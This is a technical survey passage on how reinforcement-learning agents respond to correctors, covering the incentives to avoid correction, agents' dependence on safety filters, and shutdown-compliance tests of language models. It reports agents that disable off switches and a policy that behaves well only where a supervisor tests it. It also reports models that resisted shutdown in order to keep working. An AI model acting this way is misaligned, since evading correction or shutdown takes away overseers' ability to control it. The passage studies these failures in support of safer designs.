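### Four learning objectives

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the four objectives below all lead to an optimal policy. They can lead to different policies once a corrector changes some actions. Three of them estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state, using the update

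$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma N - Q(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the *executed* action, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the estimated value of what comes next. The algorithms differ only in $N$:

| Algorithm | Value of what comes next, $N$ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$ |
| Virtual SARSA | $Q(s_{t+1}, a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the proposer's policy $\pi$ |
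| Empirical SARSA | $Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, with $a_{t+1}$ the action executed next, after any correction |

The fourth objective, *direct reward maximisation*, treats the policy as a whole and looks for the one that earns the most:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\dot\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right].$$

The subscript $\dot\pi$ means that the rewards are those the agent earns after correction.

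A variation on the warehouse robot shows how they differ. Suppose the robot can either sort boxes for 0.6 or go outside, where running back with a box earns 1 and walking back with it earns 0.8. A supervisor dislikes running and, 90 per cent of the time that the robot proposes it, sends the robot back empty-handed for a reward of 0. If we ignore discounting, the four objectives give these results:

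| Objective | Estimated value of going outside | What the robot learns | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | 1 | Go outside and propose running | 0.1 |
| Empirical SARSA | 0.1 | Stay indoors and sort | 0.6 |
| Direct reward maximisation | 0.8 | Go outside and walk | 0.8 |

Q-learning assigns running a value of 1 because it updates that value only when the robot actually runs. It then values going outside as if the robot could always run. Virtual SARSA reaches the same result because it draws the next action from the robot's own policy, which is to run.

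Empirical SARSA also assigns running a value of 1 and walking 0.8, so the robot would still propose running if it were outside. But it bases the value of going outside on what happens next, and the robot usually returns empty-handed. The robot therefore avoids the place where the supervisor corrects it, without changing the behaviour that prompts the correction. Direct reward maximisation compares total rewards, and walking earns the most.

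Langlois and Everitt prove the general versions of these results. Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the policy that would be best if nothing were corrected. Virtual SARSA is essentially the change Orseau and Armstrong had proposed to make SARSA safely interruptible. Empirical SARSA, if it converges, accounts for future corrections but not for the correction of the current action, while direct reward maximisation accounts for both.

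They also distinguish two incentives to avoid correction. Under an *adversarial state incentive*, training favours policies that move to states where corrections are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. Under an *adversarial policy incentive*, it favours policies that avoid triggering a correction in the current state. Q-learning and virtual SARSA create neither incentive, empirical SARSA creates only the first, and direct reward maximisation can create both.

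"Adversarial" describes a conflict with the corrector, but adaptation can also produce the behaviour the corrector wanted, as it did with the robot that learned to walk. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent, and the robot that kept proposing to run earned only 0.1. Whether a proposer learns to behave better or to evade the corrector's checks depends partly on how well those checks cover what people care about.

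### What the algorithms learned in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the objectives in a task with three states. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or for real, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. Doing the job properly earns 2 for real and 0 in simulation, but exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 for real and 1 in simulation. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent gets a reward of −3.

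The other two tests adapt small grid environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch environment, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for good in a corridor on the way to its goal, but it can detour to a button that disables the interruption. In the whisky environment, a drink on the way to the goal gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random.

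An evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES, which repeatedly varies a policy and keeps changes that raise the total reward, represented direct reward maximisation. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the three-state task:

| Algorithm | Choice in the three-state task | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? | Response to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real job | −2.6 | No | Yes | Ignores it |
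| Virtual SARSA | Real job | −2.6 | No | Yes | Ignores it |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | 0.6 | Yes | No | Avoids future corrections |
| UH-CMA-ES | Real job | 2.7 | Yes | No | Avoids present and future corrections |

Q-learning and virtual SARSA tried to exploit the flaw in the real job, and the supervisor stopped them. Empirical SARSA switched to the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without supervision. The reward maximiser behaved well where the supervisor tested it and exploited the flaw where it could do so undetected. An agent that always did the job properly would have averaged 1.8.

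In the three-state task, all 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The grid results come from fewer runs, reported as 15 in one part of the paper and 10 in another. Virtual SARSA's result in the off-switch environment is also less certain, because individual runs switched between strategies during training.

### Why on-policy and off-policy learning do not explain the split

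How a learning algorithm responds to corrections depends on whether their effects enter the values or total rewards it learns from. Q-learning ignores corrections, while standard SARSA adapts to them. Leike and colleagues had attributed this difference to Q-learning being off-policy and SARSA being on-policy. But virtual SARSA is also on-policy, because it evaluates the proposer's current policy, and it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are both on-policy, yet they behaved differently in the three-state task.

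Leike and colleagues' experiments with neural networks support this explanation. Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, ignored the off switch only after they changed the code to update the value of the executed action instead of the proposed one. In the warehouse example, crediting the *proposed* action would give running a value of 0.1, and Q-learning would learn to walk. The supervisor would then be part of the environment, as in the formula for $p_C$ in the first section.

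The number of steps of reward in each update also matters. Rainbow drank the whisky when its updates used one step of reward before relying on an estimate. With three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the updates included the results of several altered actions. An engineer who chooses a three-step update to speed up learning could therefore unintentionally teach a proposer to avoid its corrector.

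### What the corrections reveal about the proposer

If a proposer ignores corrections, its faults stay visible. The Q-learning robot proposes running on every trip and the supervisor overrides it on 90 per cent of them, so an engineer can see the fault by comparing proposed and executed actions. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be preferable in the three-state task because they make the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor.

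The two robots that adapt both have an intervention rate of zero, one because it has learned to walk and the other because it never goes outside, though it would run if it did. An engineer could tell them apart by placing each robot outside and looking at its proposals. This test would be less informative for a policy like the reward maximiser's in the three-state task, which behaves well when the supervisor tests it.

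A proposer that ignores corrections is easier to diagnose because it keeps making visible faults, but the corrector has to keep catching them, and the whole agent may be less safe in the meantime. For example, the supervisor misses 10 per cent of the Q-learning robot's attempts to run, whereas the walking robot never runs.

The designer chooses the update rule and which action to record, so a proposer that avoids correction does not show that the proposer alone is at fault. If the robot learns to stay indoors because of empirical SARSA, the supervisor's interruptions and the update rule are both causes. Switching to virtual SARSA would make the robot go outside again without changing the supervisor, but the robot would also resume proposing to run.

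### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and SARSA apply to *tabular* methods, which store a separate value for every combination of state and action. They also require every combination to occur infinitely often during training. If the supervisor always prevents running, the robot never experiences its result, so the value of running stays at its initial estimate. More exploration by the proposer doesn't help, because the supervisor replaces every attempt to run.

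Orseau and Armstrong therefore allow some interruptions to fail during training. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, the share that fail shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so it only halves between a thousand steps and a million. Such failures may be tolerable for a robot in the rain, but not for a filter that prevents collisions. The guarantee doesn't cover a filter that always blocks dangerous actions, and a neural network's value estimates for those actions would depend on how it generalises from other actions.

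Another problem with empirical SARSA is that its objective may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the corrector intervenes only if the policy is certain to choose a particular action. As long as the policy might choose something else, that action has the highest value, so the learner moves towards it. Once the policy is certain to choose it, the correction makes it worse than an alternative, so the learner moves away.

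A learner that ignores corrections also ignores damage to itself, because a supervisor's override and a broken motor both appear in the algorithm as a difference between the proposed and executed action. Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank the whisky because they valued later actions as if the agent could still carry them out reliably.

Designers can record the executed action after an override and the proposed action after damage, so that Q-learning ignores the override but learns to avoid the damage. This works only if the change to the action depends on what the policy does in the current state. It fails when a supervisor judges the whole policy, as in the three-state task.

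Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that this weaker form is compatible with very general learning ability. They leave open whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible, and mention methods that search directly for a policy as a possible exception.

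Developers often train robots and language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The corrector favoured whichever actions the policy was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both forms of SARSA put all their probability on the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. REINFORCE fits none of the four objectives, and Langlois and Everitt leave its general behaviour to future work.

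### Tests with deep networks

In Leike and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the off switch. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter meant to block its unsafe actions. Neural networks can therefore learn to avoid correction in practice, at least in simple simulated environments.

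In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that must reach its destination without hitting other aircraft. Its sensors give incomplete information, so its policy has a memory. During an override, a supervisor steers the drone while the policy keeps proposing actions and updating its memory.

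They used PPO, a policy-gradient method that increases the probability of actions with a positive *advantage*, meaning that they led to more reward than expected. On overridden steps, they set the proposed action's advantage to zero:

$$\tilde A_t = \begin{cases} \hat A_t & \text{if the proposed action was executed} \\ 0 & \text{if a supervisor overrode it.} \end{cases}$$

This avoids crediting or blaming a proposal for the result of a different action. But earlier actions can still receive credit or blame for what happens during an override, because their advantages include later rewards. The rule resembles empirical SARSA in this respect, and a drone trained with it could learn to avoid situations that lead to overrides. The experiment does not test this possibility, because the training overrides came at random times that the drone could not influence.

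The experiment did show that a safe override often left the drone in trouble once the policy regained control. To measure this, Conrad and colleagues simulated matching flights with and without an override, and excluded any pair with a collision during the override or in the next 15 steps. With a standard policy, the overridden flight failed while the matching flight succeeded in 23 per cent of pairs. In 15 per cent of pairs, only the overridden drone later collided.

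The policy's memory was part of the cause. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an overridden flight into the matching normal flight, without moving the drone, the later collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent. A long override was also worse than several short ones. In one test, the overridden flight failed and the matching flight succeeded in 48 per cent of pairs with a single 20-step override, compared with about 30 per cent with four five-step overrides. Clearing the memory after an override increased collisions, because it removed useful information too.

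The matching flight shows that the late collision would not have happened without the earlier override, so the corrector helped cause it even though it had already returned control. This kind of failure is hard to attribute because the proposed and executed actions are identical at the moment of collision, so a log would suggest that the proposer was responsible.

Conrad and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the policy its last proposed action and a signal showing whether a supervisor had overridden it. Across three network designs, later collisions fell from 15 per cent to 4–6 per cent, and lost successes from 23 per cent to 7–14 per cent. The designs also helped when a human operator intervened, although only one operator took part. The extra information helps the policy recover from an override, but a policy trained with avoidable overrides might also use this information to learn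 when overrides occur.

### Stop requests to language models

Tests of language models usually measure whether a trained model stops when asked, not how it learns from being overridden. The request is only text input, which the model may not follow, whereas an override replaces the model's action. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model. That program could therefore block the action even if the model doesn't follow the request.

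*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into records of software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the task set. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. In recorded developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures to comply came after a successful check. The most common stated reason there, given in about a quarter of the failures, was that the task came first. This would fit a model whose training rewarded finishing tasks, but Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish a model's motivation.

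Unclear instructions may explain some of the resistance to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs so that they could continue working on maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

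None of these tests shows what a language model would learn if a corrector replaced its actions during training. Researchers could study this by training copies of one model under the same overrides but with different rules for assigning credit, then comparing what the copies propose when the corrector is present and when it is absent.

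## When a proposer comes to depend on its safety filter

Control engineers have trained proposers with a safety filter in place, then compared their performance with the filter on and off. A proposer shows *dependence* if it performs well with its corrector and clearly worse without it. Dependence may do no harm while the filter works, but it becomes dangerous when someone switches the filter off, replaces it, or uses it in conditions its designers did not foresee.

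### Two ways to replace an unsafe action

With a backup controller $b$, a simplex filter executes

$$a = \begin{cases} u & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set} \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hamilton and colleagues use a simplex filter to keep a pendulum upright. It simulates the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the backup controller. If the pendulum would tip too far at any point, the backup controller takes over. This filter is *implicit* because it identifies safe states by simulation. An *explicit* filter uses a set of safe states that engineers have defined in advance. This takes less computing, but it is hard to define such a set without making it too cautious.

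Active set-invariance filters often use a *projection* to find the closest safe action:

$$a = \arg\min_{\tilde a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert \tilde a - u \rVert^2.$$

Here $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that are safe in state $s$. If this set is convex, there is exactly one closest action.

Suppose a car's throttle setting runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and any setting up to 0.4 is currently safe. The simplex filter's backup controller brakes fully.

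| Proposed setting | Executed by a projection filter | Executed by a simplex filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −1 |

Both filters turn many different proposals into the same action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same next state and reward, so the proposer cannot learn from experience that one is closer to safe.

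Aliasing can cause dependence. If the reward is the executed throttle setting, every proposal from 0.4 to 1 earns the maximum of 0.4 under the projection filter. A proposer that always proposes full throttle therefore does as well as one that has learned the limit, but only while the filter is in place. The simplex filter gives the proposer an incentive to learn the limit, because proposing too much throttle triggers full braking and a reward of −1.

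Aliasing can also prevent learning. Suppose the best setting is 0.2 and the reward is $1 - (a - 0.2)^2$. A proposer that starts at 0.9 earns 0.96 under the projection filter, the same as it would at 0.8 or 0.5. Small changes to the proposal don't change the reward, so a learner that improves by small steps gets no signal to move towards 0.2.

When the agent has more than one control, a projection loses only part of this information. If the filter limits the throttle but not the steering, the proposer can still learn to steer. Where two limits meet, the projection may lose information about both controls.

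### Placing the filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with a projection filter. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner trains only on its own proposals and their results. The values it learns then include the filter's effects, unlike with the objectives that ignore correction. Or the designer can make the filter the last step of the policy, so the learner's output is always the safe action.

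Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of an action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that the critic rates more highly. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives every aliased proposal the same value, so there is no such direction. With the filter in the policy, the critic values only safe actions and the problem appears in the chain rule:

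$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. In the throttle example, $\partial a / \partial u$ is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. Above the limit, the whole product is therefore zero, however much the critic favours a lower setting.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C, every training update is also identical. The arrangement does matter for deterministic policies. A critic that learns to judge proposals always has some error, which can leave a slight slope where the true values are flat. When the filter is in the policy, the chain rule gives a gradient of exactly zero there. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm with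 the filter in the policy, but with suitable remedies this arrangement matched or outperformed the other.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\lVert u - a \rVert^2.$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty in the throttle example is 0.25 for a proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.5, so training pushes the proposer towards the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties of this kind often led to better performance than a fixed penalty or none. When the filter is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not remove the zero from the chain rule, so designers have to add the penalty directly to the policy's training objective or train another critic to predict future penalties.

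### The test with 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues' ablation study is the founding test of dependence. They trained 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds each, and tested every agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The configurations combined:

- three tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions
- two learning algorithms: PPO, which is on-policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy
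- explicit and implicit versions of both filter designs in the docking tasks, and an implicit simplex filter for the pendulum
- training with or without the filter, and with or without penalties.

In the docking tasks, the agent starts 100 to 150 metres from another spacecraft and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that becomes stricter as the agent gets closer. Where interventions carried a penalty, it was 0.001 points per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking.

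The main results are for PPO with an implicit simplex filter. In 2D docking, agents trained with the filter but no intervention penalty succeeded in 92 per cent of flights with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 73 per cent with the filter on and 46 per cent with it off. In 3D docking, penalised agents did as well without the filter (92 per cent) as with it (89 per cent). In the pendulum task, agents trained with or without the penalty always succeeded, and by the end of training the filter had nothing left to correct.

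Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, partly by chance, since agents trained with different random seeds can turn out differently. They also hold that only agents trained with a filter can become dependent. But their full results show a similar drop in success when the filter is off for agents trained without one. With the same implicit simplex filter, those agents succeeded in 73 per cent of 2D flights with the filter on and 27 per cent with it off. A filter can help any agent that flies too fast, whether or not the agent has adapted to it.

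It is therefore more informative to compare the drop in both groups. The table gives success rates for PPO agents in 2D docking, first with the filter on and then with it off:

| Filter | Trained without filter or penalty | Trained with filter, no penalty | Trained with filter and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 60% → 47% | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 73% → 27% | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
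| Explicit set-invariance | 61% → 37% | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| Implicit set-invariance | 49% → 20% | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |

The set-invariance filters show adaptation most clearly. Without a penalty, agents trained with these filters lost more than 70 percentage points when the filter was off, while agents trained without one lost less than 30. Most of this difference arose because the agents trained with a filter flew better when it was on. When it was off, they did somewhat worse than agents trained without one in one case (23 per cent against 37) and about the same in the other. A proposer can therefore become more dependent on its filter without becoming much worse on its own.

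Small differences in the table mean little. The agents in the left-hand column trained without a filter, so their success rate with the filter off should be about the same in every row, but it ranges from 20 to 47 per cent. This suggests that chance or details of the set-up had a large effect.

The greater dependence on set-invariance filters fits the throttle example, in which the proposer loses nothing when the filter makes the smallest safe change but loses a lot when it switches to full braking. Hamilton and colleagues explain the designs' different effects on learning another way, arguing that a simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore.

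Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter because agents trained with it succeeded about as often without it. But with this filter off, the unpenalised agents broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average 2D flight. Even with it on, their average return was −22.5, which is possible only if they often incurred the speeding penalty included in every evaluation. The filter seems to have let much of the speeding through, so the agents may have had little protection to depend on.

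The intervention penalty was also less effective than the success rates suggest. In 2D docking, penalised agents trained with the explicit set-invariance filter docked in 80 per cent of flights when the filter was removed, but they broke a speed limit on about 153 of 391 steps. In 3D docking, agents trained with the penalty and the implicit simplex filter broke a limit on only about one step per flight. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty, so it is unclear whether a larger one would also have worked in 2D.

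Another group of agents trained without a filter but received a penalty for each actual safety violation. In 2D docking, these agents did about as well with the filter off as with it on, and Hamilton and colleagues rate this setup the most effective overall. However, the agents have to break the safety rules during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real spacecraft. If training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

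Their finding that dependence is more common with PPO than with SAC is less well supported. SAC agents rarely docked, so their success rates could not fall much when the filter was turned off. But their returns could still fall sharply. In 2D docking with the implicit simplex filter and no penalty, the average return was 0.5 with the filter on and −49 with it off.

How the system records actions also matters. In one configuration, the executed action was recorded as if the learner had proposed it. PPO agents trained this way scored 851 out of 1,000 on the pendulum task with the filter and 307 without it. They almost never docked in the spacecraft tasks. SAC agents trained with the same kind of record did well on the pendulum. One likely reason is that SAC is off-policy, so it can learn from actions that another controller chose.

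If a dependent agent crashed after someone removed its filter, the log would show the proposer as the cause, since nothing else had operated the controls. But the crash would also have other causes, including a training reward that never discouraged speeding and the decision to remove the filter.

### Removing the filter gradually

Carr, Junges and colleagues report milder effects in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). Their agents moved around small grids with incomplete information about their own position and the positions of any obstacles or other robots. The shield removed unsafe actions before the agent chose. This avoids aliasing, because the agent selected every action that was executed, but the agent still never learns what the forbidden actions would do.

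Some agents trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes and then continued without it. For others, Carr and colleagues gradually lowered the probability that the shield was active at any step. When the shield was inactive, an agent could choose a forbidden action and learn from the low reward. The counts below are averages over six tasks, with 5,000 training episodes and at most one violation per episode:

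| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Even after the shield was suddenly removed, the agents committed about half as many violations as agents that had never had one. The shield had helped them reach their goals often enough to learn a good route. In one maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps.

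Gradually removing the shield worked much better, probably because the agents could learn about unsafe actions a few at a time. This approach still requires some violations, which Carr and colleagues consider acceptable when the shield is stricter than safety requires, but they would be harder to justify if a single failure could kill someone.

### When aliasing stops learning altogether

Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing is less harmful when the filter is part of the environment, but it can still stop learning completely. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained SAC agents this way, using a smallest-change filter. The filter predicted the effect of each action with a model learned from data and added a margin for the model's errors.

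In four of ten runs of CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the agent never learned. Returns in those runs stayed between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 in the other six. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the range of possible proposals to a single executed action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

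Kushwaha and Biron then added a penalty on the squared size of each correction. At a weight of 0.3, all four failed runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137 and no violations. At a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly, so a stronger penalty is not always better. The results also depended on which actions the critic trained on. When it trained on executed actions instead of proposals, one of ten runs still failed despite the penalty.

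They also tested the trained policies on four simulated quadrotor tasks with the filter off. On average, no more than 2.1 per cent of episodes in any task broke a limit that the filter had enforced. This suggests little dependence, but only one of the four tasks is a demanding test. In that task, ordinary SAC agents trained without a filter broke one of these limits in 39 per cent of episodes, compared with 3 per cent or fewer in each of the other three.

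*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) also penalised overrides. Its agents chose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one, and a filter took over if the predicted state was unsafe. For some of the trained policies, the filter never intervened in the test flights, so switching it off would have changed nothing in those flights.

A proposer that rarely needs its filter in normal conditions may still depend on it in other conditions. The filter overrode Haroon and colleagues' best CartPole policy on 0.04 per cent of steps in normal tests, but on 13.9 per cent when the system was 30 per cent lighter than in training. Haroon and colleagues also trained agents without the filter or the penalty. These agents performed worse, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing the filter from that of removing the penalty.

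### The case for leaving the filter on

If the filter will always be there, a proposer may not need to manage without it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training with a suitable filter need not reduce the performance that an agent can eventually reach. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which meets two conditions:

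1. Whatever the proposer suggests, the executed action is safe.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

"Safe" means that the system stays in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. The theorem states that learning with such a filter never causes a failure, and that any algorithm guaranteed to converge in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one. If the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered environment, then the policy *combined with the same filter* is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy:

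$$V^{\text{policy + filter}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon.$$

A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so a proposer that follows a safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The filter also makes every executed action safe, so no proposer can earn more than the best safe policy. The best achievable value with the filter therefore equals the value of the best safe policy without it, and the designer does not have to tell the proposer about the filter or penalise interventions.

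The theorem holds even if the proposer depends completely on the filter. In the throttle example with a reward for speed, a policy that always proposes full throttle and one that proposes 0.4 are both optimal under the filter. They count as equally good because the theorem assumes the filter will always be there. Hamilton and colleagues instead judge a training method by how well the resulting agent performs without the filter. The two papers therefore differ less on the facts than on which system an engineer should evaluate.

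Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two simulated driving tasks with five random seeds each. One filter simulated each proposal followed by its fallback policy and allowed no violations. Another relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. Final performance matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter.

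Several of the theorem's assumptions often fail in practice:

- *The filter is perfect.* Oh and colleagues note that exact computation of the largest safe set does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, while their driving tasks had more than 40 observed variables. Real filters are therefore approximate and may be too loose or too strict. In Hamilton and colleagues' 3D docking task, the implicit set-invariance filter intervened on every step. Agents that had trained without it docked in 80 per cent of flights with it off, if training had penalised their violations, but in only 3 per cent with it on.
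- *The filter covers everything that counts as a failure.* Kushwaha and Biron's filter protected only some of the limits in their 3D quadrotor tasks. In the task of following a path, their agents broke one of the other limits on 12.6 per cent of steps.
- *The environment stays the same.* When Kushwaha and Biron made the 3D quadrotor 5 per cent heavier, their filtered agents broke a protected limit in every episode. Replacing the filter's learned model with an accurate physical one did not help, because the motors had too little spare thrust.
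- *Every episode starts in a state from which failure is avoidable.* The default settings of the benchmark that Kushwaha and Biron used start about two thirds of 3D quadrotor episodes with the vehicle already outside its permitted angles. They had to change the settings.
- *The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy.* Deep-learning algorithms often come with no such guarantee, and the four failed CartPole runs show that a filter can keep one from learning at all.

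The corrector can also depend on the proposer. Kushwaha and Biron first fitted their filter's model to flights by a trained policy with a little random variation, and set the margin to cover 95 per cent of the model's errors. When other trained policies flew the quadrotors, the margin covered as few as 3 per cent of errors. The original policy had nearly always responded to a given situation the same way, so the data did not show what other actions would do. In one model, the estimated effect of one of the four motors even had the wrong sign. Data with much more random variation raised typical coverage to between 88 and 96 per cent. A filter that works well with one proposer may therefore fail with another, even if neither has changed since its training.

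### Training a proposer to work with its filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, deliberately train proposers to work with a filter that will stay on. Two four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with this filter in the environment. The policy receives no penalty when the filter intervenes and no information about how the filter works.

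Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that teach safety and play together, both in their original form and with S2C's filter added after training. They ran one tournament in which both robots had the same aim and another in which one attacked and the other defended:

| Method | Same aim: wins | Same aim: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
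| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Reward penalty, filter added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
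| Constrained policy optimisation, filter added | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |

When both robots had the same aim, adding the filter made all four methods safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four, in one case by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to "cooperate with the filter". In some situations the policies kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's repeated interventions disrupted their play. A proposer can therefore do worse with a filter it has not adapted to, as well as without one it has adapted to. Either failure can come from a poor match between parts that each work well in other combinations.

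S2C also did well on a real robot against a human opponent. It played both attacker and defender, and succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, more than any of the four other methods. Ten trials per role are too few for precise comparisons, however.

Wu and colleagues tested S2C's own policy only with the filter on, so how much the policy depends on the filter is unknown. They suggest that the policy learned feints and sudden turns earlier because the filter braked or steadied the robot whenever it came close to danger, so the policy didn't have to learn safety through repeated failures. This help could also leave the policy unable to steady the robot by itself.

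## What happens when planner and executor are trained together

The robots in the last example learned to work around a filter that had stopped changing. Developers of language-model agents sometimes train the planner and executor together instead, and reward both for the same final answer.

### One reward for two roles

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits mathematical reasoning between two language-model roles. The planner, or meta-thinking agent, breaks the problem down, gives instructions and reviews progress. The executor, or reasoning agent, does the calculations and writes the final answer.

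In the simplest version, the planner writes one plan $m$ for a question $x$, and the executor writes one solution $y$:

$$P(m, y \mid x) = \pi_h(m \mid x)\,\pi_l(y \mid x, m).$$

Both roles receive a reward if $y$ is correct, with small adjustments for factors such as format. Each role has its own copy of the model, and training alternates between the two copies.

In the longer version, the roles take turns until the planner declares the problem finished. A single network plays both roles under different instructions, so every update to the planner also changes the executor. Training uses a form of GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at each question and compares their rewards. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, has the advantage

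$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If two of four attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of $+1$ and each failure gets $-1$. Every turn in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, whichever role wrote it, so a blank reply from the executor gets the same advantage as the planner's correct calculation in the same attempt.

### The executor that stopped contributing

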